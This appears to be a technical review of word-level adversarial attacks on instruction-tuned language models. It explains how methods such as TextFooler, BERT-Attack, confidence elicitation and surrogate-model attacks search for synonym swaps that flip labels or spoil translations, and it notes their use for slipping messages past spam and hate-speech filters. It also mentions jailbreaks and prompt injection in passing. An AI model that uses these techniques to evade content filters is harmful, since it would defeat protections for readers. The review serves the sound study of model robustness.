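# Word-level adversarial robustness of instruction-tuned language models in classification and translation

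## Instruction-tuned models and word-level attacks

A word-level adversarial attack changes a few whole words in a text so that a language model gives a wrong answer, even though the correct answer stays the same. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a film-review classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

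That classifier could only sort reviews. An instruction-tuned model is a language model trained further to follow written requests, so the same model can label a review or translate it, depending on what the user asks for. Researchers have applied the earlier attacks to these models. The open questions are how often changing a few words still causes a wrong label or a bad translation, and whether some models resist these attacks better than others.

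Word-level robustness matters partly for security. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, point to spam and hate-speech filters, where a spammer can reword a message until it gets past the filter and still has its intended effect on readers. Companies also use language models to sort documents by topic and to gauge the sentiment of reviews, where a seller may have a motive to manipulate the result. In translation, the reader often cannot read the original, so an error caused by an unusual word may go unnoticed. Robustness also matters when there is no attacker, because people word the same thought differently. A model whose answer changes when "spotless" replaces "perfect" will get some ordinary inputs wrong.

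### Classifying and translating on request

Before instruction tuning, text classifiers usually had a fixed set of possible answers. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the language model of that name, describes this design. The model reads the text with a special marker at the front and turns that marker into a vector C of H numbers (768 in the smaller version), which represents the whole text. For a task with K labels, developers add a weight matrix W with one row per label and train the whole model on labelled examples. The label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax rescales the K raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A review classifier with K = 2 can only answer positive or negative, and sorting news by topic requires a separately trained copy of the model. The model computes all the probabilities in a single pass through the network, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to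 System 1 Models* (2026) still lists as a feature of this design.

An instruction-tuned model generates text from which the label must be read, rather than having a row of weights for each label. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) set out the method, which they called instruction tuning, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They further trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions using ten hand-made templates per dataset. The tuned model did substantially better than the untuned one on kinds of task held out of this training.

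One way to get a label from an instruction-tuned model is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the permitted words, such as "yes" and "no", and take the larger. Wei and colleagues thought this imperfect because a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes and leave little for the word itself, so they added the list of permitted answers to the end of the prompt. Later work mostly asks the model for a label and reads it from the reply. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) asked for the model's best guesses at the sentiment of a text, offered the words "positive" and "negative", and told it to add no other words or explanation. They then used a program to extract the labels from the reply. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, close to zero so that the same text would get the same label each time.

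A model can generate a label outside the list it was given. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that is given six emotions to choose from, including joy and sadness, and answers "Happy". The evaluator must decide whether to count that as joy, an error or no answer, and the decision affects the results. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a language model as successful when it changes the label. Under that rule as written, a change from "Joy" to "Happy" is a success, even though the model has not misinterpreted the text.

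Translation works the same way, but the output needs less parsing because the whole reply is the answer. The user writes something like "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'", an example from Wei and colleagues. Their 2021 model was noticeably worse at translating from English than into it, which they attributed to its mostly English training text. Wang and colleagues treat translation as classification with an unlimited number of possible outputs, which explains why the same word changes can be used for both tasks. However, unlike a label, which is right or wrong, a translation can be slightly worse, and researchers usually grade it by its overlap with a reference translation. BLEU measures that overlap in word sequences and chrF in character sequences.

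### What counts as a word-level change

A word-level perturbation replaces, inserts or deletes whole words. Nearly all published word-level attacks replace words. Of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues collected in their software library, 12 replace words, one deletes words and three alter characters.

A perturbed text is an adversarial example only if its correct answer stays the same. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes this condition in its notation by giving the original and altered texts the same true label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) went further in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, asking that people still assign the same label, that the meaning stay the same, and that the sentence read naturally. Researchers disagree about whether real attacks produce texts that meet these conditions.

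Typing errors change a word's spelling but not the choice of word, so a human reader usually sees both the error and the intended word. Even so, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that character-level translation models were extremely brittle under both artificial and real human misspellings. Synonym swaps, unlike typing errors, leave no misspellings for a reader to notice.

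Whole-sentence paraphrase is at the other end of the range. Sultana and colleagues used one language model to work out why a filter had flagged a message, a second to turn that reasoning into instructions, and a third to rewrite the message accordingly. The procedure does not limit how many words change or how they are reordered, so a high success rate does not show how effective a few word substitutions can be.

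Jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its safety rules, are a separate subject from word-level attacks. The attacker wants a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse, and the prompt need not resemble any innocent original. Formento and colleagues note that jailbreaks and adversarial examples can differ fundamentally, even though the first automatic jailbreaks borrowed a word-swapping technique from research on the latter. Prompt injection, a related attack, hides a new instruction inside the text, such as an order to ignore the task. It tries to change what the model is asked to do, whereas a word-level attack tries to make the model do the original task incorrectly.

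### Random changes and adversarial search

Swapping words at random, without looking at the model's answers, measures how well the model handles ordinary variation in wording. An attack that uses each answer to choose the next change tests whether any permitted change makes the model fail. The results can differ enormously. For example, if five words in a review each have ten acceptable synonyms, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 versions of the text, counting the original words. If 100 of those versions make the model fail, a random draw finds one about once in 1,600 tries. Random testing would therefore make the model look almost perfectly stable, even though a good search would find a version that makes it fail.

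Formento and colleagues report figures for both guided and unguided synonym changes. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, as it classified the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, a standard dataset. When they had the model rewrite each text with synonyms, up to twenty times and without guidance, 2.2% of the originally correct answers became wrong. Their guided search, which could change at most five words, made 19.7% of them wrong. The methods also differed in their source of synonyms, since the search used a fixed collection of word vectors and the unguided method used synonyms the model generated. That difference alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap, and a test that uses only unguided changes should not count as evidence that a model resists attack.

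### What the attacker can see

How well a search works depends on what the attacker can see of the victim model. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would change if a word's numerical representation changed slightly. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama, OPT and T5 models this way in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*. With soft-label access, the attacker has no gradients but sees the probability of each label. Jin and colleagues used these probabilities to look for the words that most affected the probability of the correct label. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the final answer.

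A review from Formento and colleagues makes plain how much the probabilities are worth. It contained the words "the film is a refreshingly serious look at young women", and Llama-3-8B-Instruct labelled it positive. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" did not change the label, so an attacker with only the label would have seen no effect. Underneath, the score for negative had risen from 0.13 to 0.33. Replacing "look" with "heed" as well took it to 0.78 and the label flipped. ("Heed" is hardly English in that position, which is an objection of its own.)

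Formento and colleagues got these scores without access to the model's probabilities. They prompted the model to rate its own guesses in words from "Highest" to "Lowest", converted the words into points, and took each label's share of the total. An attacker with hard-label access can therefore recover part of the information in soft labels if the model's stated confidence roughly tracks how often it is right.

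Papers use the term "black box" differently. Jin and colleagues apply it to an attacker who sees the model's confidence scores. Formento and colleagues call that case grey-box and keep "black box" for an attacker who sees only the output. An attack that worked in a "black-box setting" in 2019 may therefore have relied on confidence scores that a customer of a commercial model today does not get. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, observe that most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores, that every call costs money, and that a long run of near-identical texts may expose the attacker. In a transferred attack, an attacker who cannot query the victim model builds examples against another model and hopes that they also work on the victim.

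### Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Three numbers recur throughout this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed items that the model answers correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all items that it still answers correctly after the attack. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of the originally correct answers that the attack turned wrong:

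ASR = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 items correctly, and 72 of those answers stay correct under attack. The attack has made 18 of the 90 correct answers wrong, so the ASR is 18/90 = 20%. The calculation excludes the ten items that the model got wrong before the attack, because they had no correct answer to change.

The formula assumes that those ten items stay wrong. Formento and colleagues count successful attacks, failed attacks and skipped items, which are those the model had already answered wrongly. They divide successes by successes plus failures to get ASR, and the formula gives exactly the same number. If an experimenter perturbs all the items, as often happens with random changes, some wrong answers will become right by luck. These offset some of the losses, so the formula understates how many correct answers the changes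 made wrong.

A low ASR does not by itself mean a more useful model. If a second invented model gets 70 items right and keeps 63, its ASR is only 10%, but it still ends up with fewer correct answers than the first. Published results show how the three numbers fit together:

| Victim model and task | Source | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews (IMDB) | Jin and colleagues | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% |
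| Llama-7b, film reviews (IMDB) | Yang and colleagues | 94.8% | 82.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, film reviews (SST-2) | Formento and colleagues | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% |

The ASR for BERT is derived from the other two figures in its row. The rows cannot be used to rank the models, because each comes from a different attack with different access to the model. Yang and colleagues' Llama-7b is also not instruction-tuned in the sense used here, because they trained it on the same dataset they tested it on.

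### From film-review classifiers to chat models

Word substitution attacks predate BERT. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack on a sentiment classifier that replaced words in film reviews one at a time, choosing each replacement by the direction of the gradient rather than by meaning. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack that did not use gradients and was designed to keep the altered texts similar to the originals in meaning and grammar, with a study of human readers to confirm the similarity. In 2019, Jin and colleagues showed that word substitution also worked on BERT, a state-of-the-art model at the time, although BERT was somewhat more robust than two older types of network. On MR, a set of short film reviews, changing about 17% of the words reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%,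 while the older networks ended at about 3%. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) presented an attack that did not need the model's output probabilities.

Researchers tested instruction-tuned models with existing attack tools, datasets and measures. Formento and colleagues used the evaluation framework from Morris and colleagues' 2020 library, and two of their three datasets were long-standing tests for classifiers. Guo and colleagues ran the same hard-label synonym attacks on BERT and three chat models, with at most 50 calls to the model per review. On the short film reviews, the attack success rate was 90.7% for BERT, 89.6% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 96.6% for Vicuna-7b and 71.7% for a variant of GPT-4o.

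Those figures show that the weakness remains in models without a fixed output layer. They are also far above the 19.7% that Formento and colleagues found on a later Llama model. But Formento and colleagues allowed at most five changed words and rejected any text that fell below a set similarity to the original, while Guo and colleagues treated similarity as an objective for the attack to optimize. These different constraints may explain much of the gap between 20% and 90%.

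## How an attacker finds the words to change

A word-substitution attack usually has five parts. The attacker ranks words by their influence on the victim model's answer and proposes replacements for the most influential ones. Filters discard replacements that damage the grammar or meaning. A search rule decides which of the remaining changes to keep, and a stopping rule ends the attempt when the model gives a wrong answer or the attacker reaches the limit on changes or model calls.

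Attackers can run the filters on their own computers, so rejected replacements never reach the victim model. Ranking and searching usually require calls to the victim, and much of the research since 2019 has been about attacks that need fewer calls or less information from each call.

### TextFooler

Jin and colleagues named their 2019 attack TextFooler, and many later attacks follow its pattern. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how the victim's label probabilities change. Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the victim gives to the correct label Y on the text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the label survives the deletion, the importance of w is the drop in that probability:

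I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the rise in the probability of Z is added:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

Suppose a victim model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting "moving" lowers this to 0.70, so "moving" scores 0.20. Deleting "superb" lowers it to 0.40 and flips the label to negative, so the score also includes the rise in the negative probability from 0.10 to 0.60. "Superb" therefore scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. With two labels, this rise always equals the fall in the positive probability, so a deletion that flips the label counts double and the word moves up the list of words to change.

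The attacker removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would break the grammar. For the most important remaining word, TextFooler collects up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. Each must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. TextFooler discards candidates with a different part of speech. It then uses a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, to compare each altered text with the original, and discards texts below a set similarity. These similarity scores substitute for a human reader's judgment and can be wrong.

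The victim labels every remaining text. If it mislabels any of them, the attacker picks the mislabeled text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the replacement that gives the correct label the lowest probability and moves on to the next word. This search is greedy because the attacker makes the best change available at each step and never undoes it.

### BERT-Attack

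A list of synonyms for a word is the same whatever sentence the word appears in. In Formento and colleagues' film review, the attack used vectors of this kind to replace "look" with "heed". The two words are similar in meaning as verbs, but "look" was a noun in the review.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacements from BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it masks each word instead of deleting it, then measures how much the victim model's raw score for the correct label falls. To propose replacements, it gives BERT the unmasked sentence and takes the K most likely words at every position.

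Li and colleagues leave the original word visible at this stage. If BERT is given "I like the" followed by a gap, "dog" fits as well as "cat". If "cat" is left in, BERT's predictions stay closer to the original meaning. Leaving the words visible also lets a single pass through BERT supply candidates for every position, whereas masking would require a separate pass for each word. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and K candidates for each of t pieces give Kᵗ combinations, so ten candidates for each of three pieces give 1,000. They rank the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, and keep the best K.

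A word can fit a sentence but reverse its meaning, as in "the film was bad" for "the film was good". Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, and for sentiment tasks they remove antonyms with a dictionary. Against a BERT classifier on long IMDB film reviews, their attack needed 454 calls per review and changed 4.4% of the words, while TextFooler needed 1,134 calls and changed 6.1%.

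### Where the calls go

TextFooler calls the model once per word to rank the words in a text. In Jin and colleagues' counts for BERT, the total number of calls grows with the length of the text. The last column divides the average length by the number of calls, which gives the approximate share of calls used for ranking.

| Dataset | Average words | Calls per text | Share spent on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
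| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 166 | 12% |
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 357 | 12% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 1,134 | 19% |
| Fake News (whole articles) | 885 | 4,403 | 20% |

Most of the calls therefore test replacements. Faster ranking can still help, especially if the attacker has fewer synonyms to try. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, delete a whole sentence at a time, find the one whose removal does the most damage, and only then examine its parts. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this reduced the calls per successful attack on IMDB from 425 to 362 and hardly changed the success rate.

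The same method did not reduce the number of calls on Llama 3, where it took at least 436, compared with 430 for deleting one word at a time. Belde and colleagues claim a reduction of about a quarter, but their example, from 484 calls to 362, uses a binary search as the baseline. That search repeatedly halves the text to find an influential word, and on these reviews it took more calls than deleting one word at a time.

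### Why a bare label breaks the pattern

All of these methods rely on the victim model's probabilities, which chat interfaces normally don't provide. Without them, F_Y(X) in the importance formula is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Deleting a single word seldom changes the label, so nearly every word scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the attacker cannot rank them. The rule for choosing replacements fails for the same reason. If none of 30 synonyms changes the label, the attacker cannot tell which one brought the model closest to an error.

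An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities can ask the model for a graded signal or train a second model that does provide probabilities.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The confidence elicitation attack of Formento and colleagues (2025) uses two prompts for each trial text. The first asks the victim model for k guesses at the label, where k is 20 for film reviews and news and 6 for StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. The second repeats the guesses and asks for a confidence in each, chosen from "Highest" (5 points), "High" (4), "Medium" (3), "Low" (2) and "Lowest" (1).

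The attacker adds up the points for each label c to get a total α_c, and divides by the total for all labels:

μ_c = α_c / Σ_j α_j

This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to one. In practice it works as a weighted vote. Formento and colleagues describe the tally only briefly, but the most natural reading is that each label starts with one point, and each guess for a label adds one point plus the points for its confidence.

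Take an invented review whose correct label is positive, and let the model make four guesses:

| Text | Guesses and confidences | Points for positive | Points for negative | Mean for positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | positive (Highest), positive (High), positive (High), negative (Low) | 1 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 17 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 17/21 = 0.81 |
| First word replaced by synonym A | positive (Highest), positive (Highest), positive (High), negative (Lowest) | 1 + 6 + 6 + 5 = 18 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 18/21 = 0.86 |
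| First word replaced by synonym B | positive (High), positive (Medium), negative (Medium), negative (Low) | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Synonym B, and a second word replaced | positive (Medium), negative (High), negative (Medium), negative (Low) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 13 | 5/18 = 0.28 |

Synonym A makes the model more confident in the correct answer, so the attacker discards it. Synonym B leaves the label positive but lowers the model's mean confidence in that label from 0.81 to 0.56, so the attacker keeps it. A further replacement then lowers the mean below 0.5, and the label becomes negative.

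The attacker chooses up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each, found with the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses. It rejects any text whose similarity to the original is below 0.84. It keeps a change that lowers the mean for the current label, and if no synonym does, it moves on to the next word.

The elicited scores can also restore TextFooler's ranking step. When Formento and colleagues deleted each word in turn and ranked the words by the fall in stated confidence, the attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded more often on film reviews but needed 36 calls per success instead of 26. The ranking did not help on StrategyQA. They also considered asking the model the same question 20 times and counting the answers. This estimated the model's uncertainty about as well as the verbal method, but each trial text would have needed 20 calls.

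The attack can work even when a model judges its own reliability poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's stated confidence scored 0.97 on film reviews and only 0.66 on StrategyQA, but the attack succeeded more often on StrategyQA. This is probably because the search compares versions of the same text. Stated confidence can be a poor guide across different questions and still fall when a particular question becomes harder for the model. The model may also have been close to changing many of its StrategyQA answers before the attack, since it got only 60% of the questions right.

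### Training a surrogate on the model's own labels

Wang and colleagues' (2025) Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack (TDOA) runs almost the whole search on a surrogate model instead of the victim. The attacker controls the surrogate and can read its probabilities.

The attacker first sends 50 texts to the victim and collects the labels it returns, including any outside the list in the prompt. A language model then turns each text and its label into vectors, and the attacker joins the two. K-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, divides the joined vectors into three clusters. "Joy" and "Happy" have similar vectors and are assigned to similar texts, so they should end up in the same cluster. The attacker replaces each text's label with its cluster number, which reduces an open-ended set of labels to three classes, and trains the surrogate to predict that number from the text alone.

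For each text, the attacker then targets the cluster whose average vector is farthest from that text's vector. Wang and colleagues aim for this "farthest label" because a small step over the nearest boundary may change the surrogate's answer without changing the victim's. In their example, a model tags a text with disappointment, annoyance, remorse and surprise. If the surrogate treats the text as negative, changing it just enough to make it non-negative could leave the "surprise" tag in place, because surprise need not be negative.

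Deletion then ranks the words much as it does in TextFooler, with the aim reversed. A word scores highly if removing it raises the surrogate's probability for the farthest label:

PS(w) = P(far | X∖w) − P(far | X)

In the sentence "Mike hate this awful food", the farthest label starts at a probability of 0.06, and removing "hate" or "awful" raises it the most. The attacker first tries synonyms of "hate" on the surrogate. "Abhor" raises the farthest label's probability the most, so the attacker replaces "hate" with it and moves on to "awful". The attacker stops when the surrogate's label changes or when the similarity to the original text falls to 0.94.

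The victim model receives no altered text until this stage. One version of the attack sends it a single candidate, and the other sends up to five, any one of which can succeed. Wang and colleagues report these as one and five queries per text, which leaves out the 50 calls for the initial labels. Those calls add a negligible 0.05 queries per text over 1,000 texts, but they add five per text for an attacker with only ten texts.

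The surrogate can be only a rough copy of the victim. Wang and colleagues train it for three passes in batches of 32, so 50 texts allow only six updates of its weights. The surrogate still seems to help, since success rates on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell by about 23 percentage points when Wang and colleagues used another chat model, Claude, instead. TDOA falls between an adaptive and a transferred attack because it fits the surrogate to each victim's labels but searches for words entirely on the surrogate.

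### Perturbing heavily and then repairing

Hard-label attacks developed before chat models handle the missing probabilities differently. SSPAttack, which Formento and colleagues used for comparison, begins by replacing many words with synonyms until the victim model gives a wrong label. The attacker then restores as many of the original words as possible and swaps the remaining replacements for closer synonyms, checking each time that the label is still wrong. TextHoaxer starts the same way, then represents all the replacements as a single table of differences between word vectors and adjusts the table to make the changes fewer and smaller.

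Formento and colleagues call this approach top-down, and their own, which adds changes to the original text one by one, bottom-up. Top-down search suits an attacker who sees only labels. Once the text is misclassified, the attacker learns from each call whether the label is still wrong after the latest repair. An attacker who starts from the original text gets the same uninformative label from every call until the label flips. The drawback of top-down search is that a heavily altered text may need many repairs, each with its own call.

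How many calls bottom-up search saves depends on whether failed attempts are counted. On film reviews with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, successful attacks took an average of 171 calls with TextHoaxer, 83 with SSPAttack and 26 with confidence elicitation. Over all attempts, the averages were 25, 11 and 22. SSPAttack's failed attempts evidently ended after a few calls, while confidence elicitation kept trying synonyms. Some calls also take longer than others. The TextHoaxer run took about six and a half hours and the confidence elicitation run about seventeen and a half, probably because each confidence elicitation trial requires 20 guesses and then 20 confidences.

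### PivotAttack, LBA and OASIS

Three attacks from 2026 try to get more out of a limited number of hard-label calls. PivotAttack works from the original text outwards. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for a small set of words S that holds the label in place. They measure this by the "retention precision" of S, the probability that the label stays the same when the words in S are kept and other words are randomly masked:

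p_S = P(f(z) = f(x))

Here f is the victim model, x is the original text and z is a randomly masked version of x that still contains S. In the example "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" has the highest retention precision of any single word but is below the required threshold. "Great" and "character" together pass the threshold and become the pivot set. The attacker then replaces those words with near synonyms.

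Label-only calls are informative here because the attacker counts how often the label stays the same over many random versions of the text. This takes many calls. A 20-word review has 20 candidates for the first pivot word, so testing five random versions of each would use up a budget of 100 calls. Liang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate set is a machine, and each call is one pull. The method keeps an upper and a lower bound on every candidate's retention precision and uses the next calls on candidates whose ranking is still uncertain. It starts by masking words at random, and abandons a text if its label almost never changes.

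The reasoning has a weak point, because a set of words may be enough to hold the label in place without being necessary for it. If a review calls a film both "great" and "superb", either word may be sufficient, so replacing only one may not change the label. The measured benefit of choosing pivots carefully is modest, and most successful attacks did not depend on it. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot set at random in attacks on an older recurrent network, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on short film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on longer business reviews from Yelp.

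LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, still starts from a heavily altered text. What it changes is the repair. A greedy search settles one position and moves to the next, so an early choice can rule out a good combination later. LBA keeps returning to the positions already altered, picking one at random each time and proposing a random synonym for it. It then decides whether the resulting text deserves a call at all. The decision follows Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method that proposes random moves and accepts them with a probability that depends on how the new state scores against the old one. Each text x′ has the score

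π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x)

Q measures a candidate's quality. Half of its weight goes to changing few words, a quarter to similarity with the original, and the rest to grammar and fluency. A measures how promising the altered position is, based on how often changes there have appeared in the wrong answers found so far. If three positions have counts of 3, 1 and 0, LBA uses softmax to convert them into about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Candidates with better scores are more likely to be accepted, but weaker ones sometimes are too, which can help the search when it gets stuck. The attacker can compute all of this without querying the victim model and sends it only the accepted candidates. In a test on BERT, only 29% of the accepted candidates produced a wrong label.

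Guo and colleagues' results also help to explain why they report such high success rates for hard-label attacks. They started LBA and the other hard-label attacks with the same random procedure, and they list one success rate for all of them at each budget. The 90.7% for BERT on short film reviews therefore shows how often replacing words at random, with no limit on how many, eventually produces a wrong label. The attacks differ in how far they then reduce the number of changed words. With a budget of 50 calls, LBA's final texts had 14% of their words changed, compared with 22% to 31% for the other attacks.

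*OASIS* (2026) combines three existing hard-label attacks without changing them. Chen, Xiao and Liang observe that different attacks succeed on different texts, so a weaker attack may succeed where a stronger one fails. The attacks run in a fixed order and share a budget of calls. If the first finds no acceptable text, the second starts again from the original with the remaining calls, and then the third does the same. A text is acceptable only if the model mislabels it and it stays within set limits on changed words and similarity.

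Seven attacks can be arranged into 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences of three. Testing them all would take a great many calls, so Chen and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the better candidates, to look for orders that combine a high success rate with few changed words. They run this search once, on 100 short film reviews with their own BERT model, and reuse the chosen order on other victims and datasets. Choosing the order therefore takes no calls to the eventual victim, but each attack still searches that victim from scratch. Only unspent calls pass from one attack to the next, so information gathered by one attack about which words matter is lost.

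## When a changed sentence still means the same

A changed label shows a fault in the victim model only if the correct label has stayed the same. Write f(x) for the model's answer to a text x, and y(x) for the correct answer. An altered text x′ exposes a fault when

f(x) = y(x), y(x′) = y(x) and f(x′) ≠ y(x′).

The dataset supplies y(x), but nobody has labelled x′. The attack program therefore uses y(x) as the label for x′ and records a success whenever the model's answer differs from it. If y(x′) is not the same as y(x), the program may count a correct answer as a successful attack.

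*Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which BERT-Attack replaced "top" with "bottom" in a review praising a film that "rivals the top japanese animations of recent vintage". A film that rivals the worst animations is a bad film, so a model that switches to "negative" has classified the changed sentence correctly.

### Label, meaning, grammar and suspicion

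In papers on word-level attacks, a changed sentence usually has to keep its true label and its meaning, be grammatical, and not look altered to a reader. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) treats meaning, grammar and suspicion as separate constraints, because a text can satisfy one and break another. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" is ungrammatical but means the same as Shakespeare's line. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps the meaning, but a reader would suspect it had been altered.

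If a changed sentence keeps its meaning, its correct label usually stays the same too. Morris and colleagues imagine an exception in which the task is to sort passages into modern and early modern English, so replacing "why" with "wherefore" would keep the meaning but change the correct label. In real attacks, the meaning can change while the correct label stays the same. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reproduces a news story about a poisoned Ukrainian politician in which "a scientist who analyzed his blood" became a scientist who analyzed his "lineage". The story is still world news, so a topic classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. A translator that renders "lineage" faithfully is correct, because the sentence now makes a different claim.

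Sometimes the original label is questionable. Formento and colleagues give the example of a news item about a Hollywood producer suing for $20 million in royalties. The dataset labels it "World", but replacing "Producer" with "Producing" changed the model's answer to "Business". Many readers would have chosen "Business" for both versions, so the successful attack is weak evidence of how well the model understands the text.

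### How many replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined the replacement words. They began with PWWS, a 2019 attack that uses WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms by sense. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It lists "urge" under a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses, so it may change the review to "I highly urge it".

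Chiang and Lee counted 26,600 replaced words in 4,140 successful PWWS examples against a BERT news classifier. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in its intended sense, about 75% were synonyms of another sense, and about 4% were other forms of the same word. The examples averaged more than six replacements each, so very few can have used only synonyms that matched the intended sense.

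Other sources of candidates contained even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each of a set of words that TextFooler had replaced, using counter-fitted word vectors, which researchers adjust to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense. BERT's candidates averaged 0.08 such synonyms when the original word was masked and 0.14 when it was visible, and occasionally included an antonym.

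These figures are probably too strict a measure of validity. Chiang and Lee used software to decide which sense each word had and did not ask people to rate the results. A replacement can fit its sentence without being a WordNet synonym, and a poor one can leave the label unchanged, as "lineage" did. Their 20% is the share of replacements that were dictionary synonyms in context, so it does not show that 80% of the attacks were unfair.

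### Where the automatic filters fail

One common filter meant to remove an attack's bad candidates requires the old and new words to have similar vectors. Chiang and Lee tested how well this separates true synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With counter-fitted vectors, the filter scored 0.98 at telling true synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at telling them from synonyms of the wrong sense. It scored 0.43 when the other replacements were forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". The vectors of these forms tend to be closer to the original word's than those of true synonyms are, so a stricter threshold favours changed word endings, many of which are ungrammatical.

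Sentence encoders have trouble distinguishing antonym substitutions from synonym substitutions. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news text and measured its similarity to the original. Antonyms lowered similarity by about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while many attacks set their similarity threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The changed text still shares most of its words with the original, and most encoders have not been trained to tell such similar texts apart.

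Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by training the language model that proposes the replacements on sets of three sentences: the original, a version with synonyms and a version with antonyms. The training pulled the original's vector towards the synonym version's and away from the antonym version's. Their model proposed "high" instead of "bottom", giving "the high japanese animations", which keeps the praise but is unnatural English. Another of their improved examples, "the script are immaculate", is ungrammatical.

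A threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing how the attack applies it. The 0.84 that Formento and colleagues use is an angular similarity. If θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians, the score is

s = 1 − θ/π.

A score of 0.84 therefore corresponds to an angle of about 29° and a cosine similarity of 0.88. According to Chiang and Lee's list of settings, BERT-Attack never requires a cosine above 0.7. BAE, another attack that uses BERT, requires 0.936. However, it compares each new text with the version before the latest replacement instead of with the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

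The film review in which "refreshingly" became "blithely" and "look" became "heed" shows how flawed an accepted substitution can be. "Refreshingly" was the clearest word of praise in the sentence, whereas "blithely" suggests carelessness. The new sentence changes the meaning, is ungrammatical and looks altered, and it is uncertain whether the correct label is still positive.

Formento and colleagues let this search continue after the label had changed. In a later step, "fanciful touches" became "awesome touches", and the score for negative rose from 0.78 to 0.94. The higher score may be reasonable for the damaged sentence, even though "awesome" is a positive word, because the sentence begins with "although". A reader who sees "although laced with humor and a few awesome touches" expects a complaint to follow.

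Part-of-speech filters might not have caught either example. "Top" and "bottom" are both adjectives in the animation review, and "heed" is a noun in "pay heed". Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

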